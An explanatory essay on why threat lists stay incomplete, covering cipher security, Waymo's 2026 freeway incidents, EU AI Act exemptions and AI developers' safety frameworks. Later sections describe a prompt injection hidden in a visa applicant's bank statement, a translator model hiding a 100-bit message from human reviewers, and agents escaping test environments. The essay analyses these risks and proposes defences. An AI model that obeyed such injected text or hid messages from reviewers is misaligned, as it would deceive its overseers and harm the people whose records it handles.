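With logarithms to base 2, the factor multiplying *n* is 1 when *n* is 65,536 and still about 0.66 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰. It shrinks very slowly, but it eventually falls below any positive number, so the hypothesis is false.

A weaker hypothesis from 1990 is compatible with the new algorithms. Brunner and colleagues show that most of the conclusions drawn from the stronger hypothesis still hold under the weaker one, with slightly smaller exponents. They also discuss which assumptions to use if the weaker hypothesis is also false.

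### Lattices and the statement of December 2026

Many of the replacements for RSA use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. NIST's standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them more efficient. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the number of operations the algorithm needs grows much more slowly with the size of each structured component than it does for earlier attacks. At the sizes people use, however, the algorithm needs far more operations than those attacks. It would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest version of either standard this way.

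An example shows how both can be true. Suppose an old attack takes 2^*n* steps and a new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × *n*³. When *n* is 256, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰²⁴. The new attack takes fewer steps only when *n* exceeds about 1,030. The standards keep the size of each component at 256 and gain strength by adding more components, so the components may never be large enough for the new attack to be faster.

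According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the work made Anthropic less confident about the long-term strength of structured lattices but more confident about unstructured ones. Structure makes a cipher faster, but it can also give an attacker something to exploit.

A failed attack is better evidence that a cipher is secure when the attacker is more capable. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a cipher has a serious weakness, and a team with a 50% chance of finding such a weakness finds nothing. The chance that the cipher has one falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 11%. If the team had only a 5% chance of finding it, the figure falls to just over 19%. The Cryptography Incident Review Group therefore asked AI companies to publish which systems had resisted attack, what the companies had tried, and how much effort they had put in.

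On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced jointly that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected systems or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's new standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and pose no immediate threat to the public. They also urged everyone to move to the new standards quickly, so the weaknesses are presumably in older cryptography of the kind those standards replace. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

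They had already informed the US government. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency told the operators of military and intelligence systems to speed up their own transition. In a joint statement the same day, the agency and two other government bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat to current cryptography. According to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), The New York Times reported that the agency had asked both companies to suspend their research on cryptography. The companies appear to be continuing and argue that a pause would not stop adversaries from finding the same things.

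The people inside the companies and the government now know of more attacks than everyone else, so these weaknesses are no longer unforeseen to them. A bank that uses the affected systems knows only that some weakness exists. That is reason enough to replace old ciphers, but the bank doesn't know enough to check whether an attacker has already used the weakness.

### Whether a cipher's strength changed

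Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". This is the intrinsic view of richness, and it is easier to defend for ciphers than for old software, because the mathematics behind a cipher doesn't change, whereas programmers can introduce a flaw by reorganizing code, as they did with FFmpeg in 2010. The attack on SIKE would have worked on the day its designers proposed the scheme. An eavesdropper who had recorded a SIKE exchange in 2018 could have read it in 2022, so the discovery exposed messages sent while experts still believed the scheme was sound.

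An attack lowered HAWK-256's security rating from 64 bits to 38, although the scheme itself had not changed. The rating depends on what people know how to do. In 2006 the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway argued that, for some tools, security can only be rated this way. A hash function condenses a file of any length into a short string, such as 256 bits, and it is secure only if nobody can produce two files with the same string. There are more possible files than strings, so some files must share a string, and a program that simply prints two of them must also exist. That program would run in an instant, so a fast attack exists for every hash function of this kind. People can rely on these functions only because nobody knows which program to write.

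Rogaway's argument doesn't carry over directly to encryption, because each user picks a new random key and no program of reasonable length could contain the answers for all of them. For a given cipher, type of computer and program length, there is a definite minimum to the average amount of computation an attack needs. This minimum depends on the mathematics and is the same for every observer. The published rating is an estimate of it that can be too high but not too low, because a working attack proves only that breaking the cipher takes *at most* a certain amount of computation. The cipher's users need to know that it takes *at least* a certain amount. Further attacks can lower the rating, but failed attempts can't prove that the true minimum is high, however many there are.

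Each reading is therefore right about a different statement. A cryptographer who said in 2021 that SIKE was secure was wrong, even though every expert would have agreed, but would have been right to say that the best published attack on it was impractical. The second statement remained a true description of 2021 after the scheme had failed.

### What anyone has proved about hardness

Researchers have proved, without any assumptions, some lower limits on the computation that problems require, but few of these limits help cryptographers. For example, finding the winner in chess on an *n* by *n* board is certainly hard. But a cipher must be both hard to break and easy to use for someone who has the key, and nobody has proved that any problem has both properties.

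Shannon showed in 1949 that nearly every function of *n* yes-or-no inputs requires a circuit with about 2^*n*/*n* logic gates. For 128 inputs, that is about 2¹²¹ gates. Proving this for a particular function is hard, much as Chaitin found that nobody can prove a particular long string to be complex. In 2022 Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang set a record by proving that a specific function requires about 3.1 × *n* gates. For 128 inputs, that is about 400 gates, few enough for an attacker to build easily.

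Stronger limits exist for restricted kinds of algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that earlier researchers had proved that any method for shortest paths that only adds and compares distances in certain ways needs about *n*³ steps. The proof is still correct, but the limit does not apply to the new algorithm, which turns the problem into counting triangles and solves it by multiplying matrices of whole numbers. Reading the theorem as a limit on all algorithms would be the same mistake as taking the limits of chemistry for limits on every way to make gold.

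A limit proved only for restricted attackers is more useful if real attackers share the restriction. In 2016 the computer scientist Ran Raz proved that anyone trying to learn a secret string of *n* bits from a certain kind of random clue needs either more than *n*²/25 bits of memory or an exponentially large number of clues. He used this to design a cipher with a key of *n* bits that is secure, without any unproved assumption, against every attacker with less memory than that. With a key of a million bits, the threshold is 40 billion bits, or 5 gigabytes. An ordinary laptop has more memory than that, so the theorem would not guarantee security against someone using one.

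## The approved driving conditions of driverless cars

A company that wants to run driverless cars states the conditions in which they will drive, which engineers call the car's operational design domain. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) quotes the usual definition, the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". The company collects evidence that its cars drive safely in these conditions, because nobody can prove a theorem about traffic like the one Shannon proved about the one-time pad.

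In 2018 California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave Waymo, a sister company of Google, the state's first permit to test cars on public roads with nobody at the wheel. According to *Waymo Issued California’s First Permit to Test Driverless Cars on Public Roads* (Stumpf, 2018), the cars could drive in and around Mountain View, Palo Alto and three neighbouring towns, by day or night, in weather no worse than fog and light rain. They could use city streets, rural roads, and highways at up to 65 miles per hour. A template from the industry group AVSC also has headings for the road surface, other road users, roadside objects and the car's data connection.

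A list of approved driving conditions is a model of the road. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) distinguishes the two, using "operational domain" for what the world contains and "operational design domain" for what the car is built to handle. A permit may allow highways without mentioning everything a highway can contain, such as a closed lane or a police officer on foot.

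The list can also keep cars out of conditions the company doesn't fully understand. A company that bars its cars from driving in snow doesn't have to know everything that could go wrong there, but the cars do have to detect when snow starts to fall. That is harder than keeping them within a mapped area.

### Known and unknown, hazardous and not hazardous

The main standard for dealing with gaps in the model is ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization. As ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022) explains, an older standard covers faults, such as a sensor that stops working. ISO 21448 covers cars in which every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough, for example because the software misinterprets camera images. It requires the absence of *unreasonable* risk, so some risk may remain.

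The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether they make the car behave dangerously.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A red light, at which the car reliably stops | A type of roadworks that the car is known to misread |
| **Unknown** | An odd object nobody thought of, which the car would avoid anyway | A situation nobody thought of, in which the car would do something dangerous |

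Engineers try to shrink both hazardous groups. They can examine the known scenarios one at a time and either improve the car or keep it away from those scenarios. They can't examine scenarios they haven't thought of, so, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains, they have to show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. A draft of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2021), gives the example of allowing at most one accident per so many kilometres, based on traffic statistics. The company must also keep monitoring the cars once they are in service.

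Whether a driving scenario is known depends on the observer, but whether it is hazardous depends on the car and the road. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes "known" and "unknown" in terms of what people know beforehand, and the draft notes that a gap in a car's specification may be known at one time and unknown at another. In this respect the standard treats richness as relative to the engineers' knowledge. A test driver who discovers a dangerous scenario moves it from the table's unknown row to its known row without making it any safer.

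A company that follows the standard therefore only has to claim that the scenarios missing from its list cause little harm in total. This is a weaker claim than saying the list is complete, and the company can test it.

### Why nobody has a complete list

Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, tried to list what engineers need to check. They grouped the factors into driving conditions, objects and events, the car's own manoeuvres, and its faults and limitations. The list includes funeral processions, blue stop signs, bouncing drink cans, squashed insects on a sensor and temporary traffic rules during a hurricane evacuation. Although both engineers had worked on a variety of autonomous vehicles, they called the list "almost certainly incomplete".

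The combinations are a bigger problem than the entries. If each of the four headings had 50 entries, there would be 50⁴, or 6.25 million, ways to choose one from each, and a real street usually contains several objects at once, which adds more combinations. Koopman and Fratrik want engineers to deal with every combination, either by showing that the car can handle it or by excluding it from the operational design domain. They warn that a combination can be dangerous even if the car handles each part well.

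A collision in May 2026 fits this warning. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic at a junction. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. Once the way ahead looked clear, the car drove on without a signal and collided with another vehicle. Officers directing traffic and vehicles blocking the view are both ordinary, but the software didn't keep the car stopped when the officer was hidden.

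Engineers can't dismiss strange combinations as unlikely. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet a once-in-a-million-miles event about once a century. Waymo's cars had driven a little over 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace, about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet meets such an event roughly four times a week.

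### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company paused its freeway rides and in June recalled all 3,871 of its cars to change their software. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports that the recall covered at least 13 such incidents. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes the recall filing's explanation that the cars had failed to recognise the roadworks or were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

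Freeway rides resumed in July. Between 1 October and 6 November, another eight cars entered closed lanes. On 6 November, Waymo changed where its cars could drive, to keep them away from closures, but Tiền Phong reports that three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. Early that month, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway.

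On 11 November the Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in other states. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for officers directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a remedy for the freeway-lane recall.

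Seven years earlier, Koopman and Fratrik's list had already included construction zones, police stops, people directing traffic and floods. Floods led to another recall in the spring of 2026, after a Waymo car in San Antonio slowed down for a flooded road but didn't stop. So people had foreseen these hazards, but "construction zone" is a single entry that covers countless arrangements of cones, signs and lorries. A list can be complete at that level of detail and still leave out the particular arrangement that a car will misread.

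Waymo knew by May at the latest that closed freeway lanes were a hazard, and its engineers then issued an update meant to address it. The update may have helped with some closures but not with all of them, much as KataGo learned to handle the ring positions it had trained on but not rings in general. Something similar seems to have happened with school buses. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 for passing stopped buses, and federal investigators are now looking into further violations, most of which happened after the company said it had installed the fix.

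Of the two November restrictions, keeping cars away from closed lanes works only if the company or the car can tell which lanes are closed, while keeping cars off freeways requires only a map. California's freeway ban therefore protects road workers there from mistakes that nobody has yet discovered, as the cut cable did in the invented example, but passengers can't take the cars on freeways.

### How an incomplete list can go with fewer injuries

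On ordinary streets, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo reports 0.67 per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023, or 82% fewer. The figures include all injury crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, though it publishes the data behind them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent body, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the institute found a similar reduction in injury crashes, 81%, and a 68% reduction in all crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than human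 drivers'.

Jacobs cautions in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the comparison doesn't show how Waymo would do against an alert driver. Jacobs also notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and that slower crashes tend to be less severe.

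Neither comparison includes freeways. The 82% is therefore no argument against California's bar, and the bar doesn't cast doubt on the 82%.

The breakdown by crash type helps explain how a car can have gaps in its list and still hurt fewer people. These are some of Waymo's figures for crashes with injuries.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
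| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Involving only one vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Most injuries on city streets happen in a few familiar situations, and engineers have had plenty of practice with those. If situations that nobody had listed caused another 100 injury crashes over the same distance, the total would rise from 182 to 282, which is still 72% below the human figure. Human drivers don't have a complete list of what can happen on a road either, and they make many of their mistakes in situations they know well.

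A car can also respond sensibly to something it doesn't recognise. Stumpf reported in 2018 that Waymo had designed its cars to stop safely and contact the company for help when the software couldn't make sense of a situation. This one response can handle many unlisted situations, but not all of them, because the software has to detect that it can't make sense of them, and it evidently failed to do so in the cars that drove between the cones.

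### How many miles are enough

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the policy institute RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that.

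Google's fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. The table compares this imaginary fleet with Waymo's, which has recently been driving about 200 million miles a year. The last two rows give the miles needed for an 80% chance of proving a 20% improvement, if the cars are that much better.

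| What the miles should show | Miles needed | Fleet imagined in 2016 | Waymo's pace in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than that of human drivers, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years | 1.4 years |
| Injury rate 20% lower | 161 million | 7.3 years | 0.8 years |
| Death rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 500 years | 55 years |

Waymo has therefore driven far enough to settle the question about injuries on ordinary streets, but it says it can't yet draw a conclusion about deaths alone. A large reduction in deaths takes fewer miles to prove than a small one. In 578 million miles, human drivers at the 2013 rate would cause about 6.3 deaths. A fleet with a death rate 80% lower would cause about 1.3, with an 87% chance of two or fewer. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of a count that low. At its present pace, Waymo would reach 578 million miles around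 the beginning of 2028. That distance is a rough estimate, because the human rate covers all American roads and a fair test would need a rate for the same streets the fleet drives on.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before companies released the cars. Waymo's record doesn't contradict them, because the company collected nearly all of its evidence after it had started driving without a human in the car. The record is good evidence about the next few million miles on the same streets, but nobody had it when regulators approved the first ride. The best a regulator could do was to start with a few towns and allow more as the cars drove more miles. Kalra and Paddock had recommended a similar approach, with pilot studies and rules that change as the evidence comes in.

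### Why past miles are evidence about future ones

A driverless car's next million miles on the same streets will be much like its last million, because few things on the road seek out its weaknesses. Rain falls whether or not it interferes with the car's sensors. Other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians do adapt to the car, but nearly all of them are trying to avoid a collision. The crash rate will therefore include unforeseen situations in proportion to how often they occur. By contrast, a long record of successful tests did little to protect old software from attackers who could read the code and look for flaws.

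An invented example shows how little this depends on having a list. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of strange event, each of which happens once in a billion miles, and one strange event in a hundred causes an injury. After 271 million miles, a fleet would have encountered only about 24% of the kinds and would still be encountering seven or eight new ones every million miles, so its list would be far from complete. Yet the crash statistics would already include about 27 injury crashes caused by strange events, or 0.1 per million miles. The kinds not yet encountered would cause injuries at no more than that rate.

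The argument fails when the road or the car changes. Waymo's miles on city streets are weak evidence about freeways and no evidence about snow, which Waymo says hardly ever falls in the cities it serves. In November 2025 California expanded the area where Waymo may operate to include the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, as CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports. Every software update also slightly changes how the car drives. Waymo combines the crashes of all its versions because the figures for a single version would be too small to prove much.

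Rare events are also a problem, especially if they affect many cars at once. Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats every mile as independent, but the cars in a fleet may all make the same mistake. Seven of them entered closed lanes on the same day in May, and a power cut in San Francisco stopped a number of them. An event that endangered the whole fleet once in twenty years would probably be missing from the record. Crash statistics also leave out lucky escapes. None of the 11 cars that entered closed lanes in October and November hit anything, but if each had faced a 24% chance of a collision, the chance of all 11 getting through would still have been about 5%.

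People who interfere with the cars on purpose are the clearest exception, because they look for weaknesses. Koopman and Fratrik's list includes attacks on the vehicle, but ISO 21448 largely leaves them out. ISO assigns attacks on a car's software to a separate security standard, and its draft also excludes tricks such as using a fake hand to fool a sensor on the steering wheel. The separation makes sense because the number of attacks last year is a poor guide to what a new attacker will do next year. Somebody who knew that the cars sometimes drive between cones could set out cones to send one the wrong way. An attacker who found a flaw in the shared software might be able to misdirect thousands of cars in an afternoon, although a stop button wired directly to the brakes would still work. Even 271 million miles without such an attack would be very weak evidence about whether one would succeed.

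## Certifying AI uses as narrow in European law and developers' safety frameworks

Waymo had to build up a record on the road before California let its cars go further. By contrast, a company that sells AI to offices and public authorities in the European Union may be able to avoid most of the rules for high-risk systems by declaring, before the first sale, that its product performs only a "narrow procedural task".

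The rules come from the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Annex III lists uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, education, policing and border control. Systems for these uses count as high-risk, and their providers, the companies that put them on the market, must meet extra requirements, for example on accuracy and human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out an exemption in its third paragraph. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and it meets this test by satisfying any one of four conditions.

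The table pairs each condition with examples adapted from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

| Condition | Would probably qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Ranking the applications, or marking some as "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
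| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones, for an official to review | Working out criteria from past decisions and reassessing a case by them |
| Preparing for an assessment | Giving an official the relevant laws and guidelines | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

The provider decides whether a condition applies and must put its assessment in writing before the system goes on sale. According to the European Commission, the assessment should describe the system's purpose, explain why the system falls under Annex III, name the condition and justify relying on it, and explain why the system doesn't profile people. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the rules.

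*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept the registration but deleted two items from it, including a short summary of the provider's grounds. Authorities can still demand the full reasoning. Anyone else who looks up a system in the database will learn which condition the provider relied on, but not why.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. In the European Commission's examples, customs software that judges shipments by their contents and route doesn't profile anyone. Software that looks for unusual hiring decisions by evaluating recruiters' personal characteristics profiles the recruiters, so it stays high-risk even if it meets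 the condition on past decisions.

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that it had not adopted a final version by 20 November. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gives the end of the year as the target. Even the final guidelines won't bind the courts. The duties for systems listed in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices apply from 2 August 2028.

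### Task, capability and surroundings

The exemption depends mainly on the task. The European Commission determines a system's purpose from what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Once a system meets one of the four conditions, nobody has to assess separately whether it poses a risk. A system is not exempt merely because a human makes the final decision.

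Capability matters for systems that can do many things. If a provider presents a chatbot as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the chatbot's purpose, particularly if its abilities make them feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough to exclude uses that the advertisements promote. But for a product with one clearly described task, the draft sets no limit on how capable its model can be.

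When several AI systems work together, whether one of them is exempt also depends on the others. A module that only sorts files loses its exemption if it belongs to a larger system whose combined output materially influences a decision about a person. The European Commission applies this to AI agents that coordinate their actions, so a provider can't avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless.

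One of the Commission's examples shows what the test leaves out. A visa office uses AI to put each scanned document into one of four folders and to mark exact duplicates, so there are 4 × 2 = 8 possible outputs for each document. Suppose a language model does the sorting, and an applicant hides an instruction to it in a bank statement. If the surrounding software accepts only those eight outputs, the worst the model can do is misfile documents. A hundred documents can be misfiled in too many ways to list, but none of them sends a document outside the office. Misfiling can still do harm, because an officer who doesn't find a bank statement in the right folder may refuse the visa.

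Suppose the office also gives the model an email account so it can return incomplete forms to applicants. The Commission lists flagging incomplete forms for return among the tasks that could qualify. But with email access, a hidden instruction might get the model to send one applicant's passport to another. Adding email changes only a few words in the task's description, but it creates many more ways for the task to go wrong.

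The Act therefore uses "narrow" in a different sense from AI safety researchers. A narrow task in the Act is one with little influence on a decision about a person. That is a reasonable test for a law meant partly to protect people from unfair decisions, and other European laws cover leaked passports. But a provider can hold a valid exemption for a system that acts in a rich domain, so a customer who takes the exemption as evidence that someone has listed the threats will be mistaken.

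### Promises that start with "if"

The companies that build the most capable models sell each one for thousands of tasks, so they can't describe its risks by naming a task. Several have instead made if-then commitments, promising a safeguard if a listed danger sign appears. Holden Karnofsky, who promoted the term in 2024, gave roughly this example: if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure users can't easily get that help from it.

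People who disagree about the danger can agree on such a promise, because someone who thinks the ability will never appear expects that the promise will never have to be acted on. It also spares developers from building expensive safeguards years too early. But the promise doesn't protect against a danger that isn't on the developer's list or that the tests don't detect, and it may fail if the safeguard isn't ready in time.

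Anthropic has changed the "then" part of its if-then commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Since version 3, published in February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

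Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's argument may explain why pausing alone could leave the world no safer, but it doesn't help someone who wants to rely on the promise. An outsider could check the old commitment by looking only at Anthropic, but to know whether the new one applies, they also need to know how close its competitors are. OpenAI similarly reserved the right in 2025 to adjust its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

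### Which threats the developers list

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model reaches the "high" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the "critical" level if it could open routes that didn't exist before. The critical level therefore covers unforeseen options, although somebody still has to recognise one when it appears.

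The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. It also includes an exploratory section on models that might undermine human control. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models can use the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers must comply with the Act either way. According to Legal 500, the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

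| | Threats listed | Threats not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Regular reports must state how the company chooses which threats to assess |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; self-improvement | A second list for further research, including nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves |
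| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; hacking; manipulation; automated AI research; loss of control (exploratory) | The company expects to add to the list as it learns more |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; loss of control; hacking; manipulation | Signatories must look for other large-scale risks from each model |

The developers' lists of threats overlap, but their differences show how much the lists depend on the observer. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the threats it tracks, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation. The companies had different views of which threats belonged in a safety framework, and the world had not changed enough in those months to explain the difference.

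Developers also decide which threats to list partly by whether they can measure them. OpenAI tracks a threat only if it is measurable and meets other criteria. Anthropic is concerned about AI that automates research in energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, but for now it evaluates only the automation of AI research, partly because the other fields are harder to assess. This is a sensible way to use limited effort, since a threshold nobody can measure will never trigger a safeguard, but it means that a threat's absence from the tests is weak evidence that the threat is small.

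A developer can also act on a threat for which it has set no threshold. The table of thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no entry for hacking, yet three months earlier the company had held back Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. The table is therefore not a full list of the threats Anthropic worries about, and it omits the one behind the company's most visible safety decision of the spring.

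The Code of Practice has the most demanding procedure for unlisted threats. For each model, signatories must consider possible risks to public health, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and select those large enough to assess. They must also include open-ended tests, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour without a particular threat in mind. These tests can reveal threats nobody had thought of, but as with old software, finding none is weak evidence that a better evaluator would find none.

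Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes closest to a narrowness certificate. One section is headed "Threat modeling is sufficient", which amounts to a claim about the company's own list of threats. Like ISO 21448 for driverless cars, the report separates known problems from unknown ones. Anthropic argues that the expected harm from the misalignment it has found in its models is low, and that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not found. One limitation it mentions is that a model's relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

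Testing a dangerous ability safely also requires isolating the test from outside systems. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* mentions that in 2026 AI agents left test environments and reached real companies' systems.

### Drexler's case for bounded tasks

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can have very capable AI without foreseeing everything that a very capable agent might do. He thinks a large collection of AI services could provide the same abilities as the single agent with its own long-term goals that researchers often picture. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a book or designing a circuit, on a fixed budget of time and computing power, and the task would end when the service delivered its product. Developing new AI services is also a series of bounded tasks, so on his account even rapid progress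 in AI doesn't require an agent with open-ended goals.

He adds that training for a task restricts a system as well as improving it. If developers reward a translation system for fast, cheap and accurate translations, any computation it spends on something else makes it slower and more expensive, so training should tend to remove that computation. Yudkowsky's chess program, which plays brilliantly but does not look for ways to bribe the referee, is a good example of an agent that is very capable at one task and harmless outside it.

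The essayist Gwern Branwen had objected in 2016 that customers will prefer agents, because an AI that can choose which data to look at, run its own experiments and act on the results should do better than one that waits for instructions, and it saves the cost of a person to give them. Branwen's prediction has mostly come true, as developers now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer. This is consistent with Drexler's argument that bounded services could do the work, since he didn't claim that customers would insist on them. But anyone who relies on his approach has to keep the boundaries in place against commercial pressure.

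A harder problem is that services pass their outputs to one another and to people. Suppose a translation service can only turn one text into another, and that a hundred words in a contract each have two equally good translations. The contract then has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, acceptable translations. By choosing among them, the service can hide a 100-bit message, enough for a twelve-character password, in a text that any human reviewer would approve. Another program that knew the code could read the message.

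The boundary can be repaired in this case. If a simple program replaces each of the hundred words with one of its two translations at random, the hidden message disappears, however clever the translator was. Drexler has suggested a more general defence: having systems with different training and no shared history check one another's work, which makes it difficult for them to collude. Both defences depend on someone having thought of the channel, and the random program would not remove a message hidden in the punctuation.

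The European Commission's rule for combined systems fits this problem well. A firm could describe a translator, a planner and a purchasing program as three bounded services, each easy to understand, and connect them into a system that buys things based on its own plans. That system could be unsafe even if each service is safe.

### Flagging every reliance on narrowness

Yudkowsky starts from the opposite assumption. He thinks anyone planning for AI that is smarter than people should assume it may look for the smallest loophole in the argument for its safety. He therefore recommends a conservative standard for calling a domain narrow. His working rule is to flag any plan that relies on the agent having few strategies.

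For the translator, the flags would include the assumptions that it can output only text, that no reader will follow instructions hidden in the text, and that the program that randomizes the words has no flaws the translator could exploit. Drexler could accept every one of these flags without giving up his proposal, because the rule lets people rely on narrowness as long as they notice they are doing so. If Layzell had written down his assumption that the mains was the only outside signal his circuits could pick up, a colleague might have asked about the computers in the room.

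The rule gives no help in deciding which flags are acceptable. A plan for an ordinary office might collect hundreds of flags, and a manager who sees that many on every plan will soon stop reading them. People also can't flag an assumption they haven't noticed. A mathematical proof deals with part of this problem, because a proof checker rejects any step that depends on an unstated premise.

### Safety proofs relative to a world model

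In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed proofs of this kind for AI systems. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification.

The world model needn't predict exactly what will happen. It can allow for a whole set of possible worlds, *W*. If *H* is the harm to be avoided and *π* is the way the AI system chooses its actions, the verifier has to establish that

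*P*_w(*H* | *π*) ≤ *ε* for every world *w* in *W*

where *P*_w is the probability in world *w* and *ε* is a small number. The guarantee applies to the real world only if the real world behaves like some member of *W*. The chance that it doesn't is not included in *ε*, so anyone who wants the total risk has to add it, as in the model-error formula for the nuclear calculations.

An invented example shows how such a proof can cover an AI of any ability. An AI controls the valve that fills a 100-litre water tank. Between the AI and the valve sits a simple program, the gatekeeper, which reads a level sensor once a minute and shuts the valve if the reading is 90 litres or more. The world model has three premises:

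- Water enters only through the valve, at no more than 2 litres a minute.
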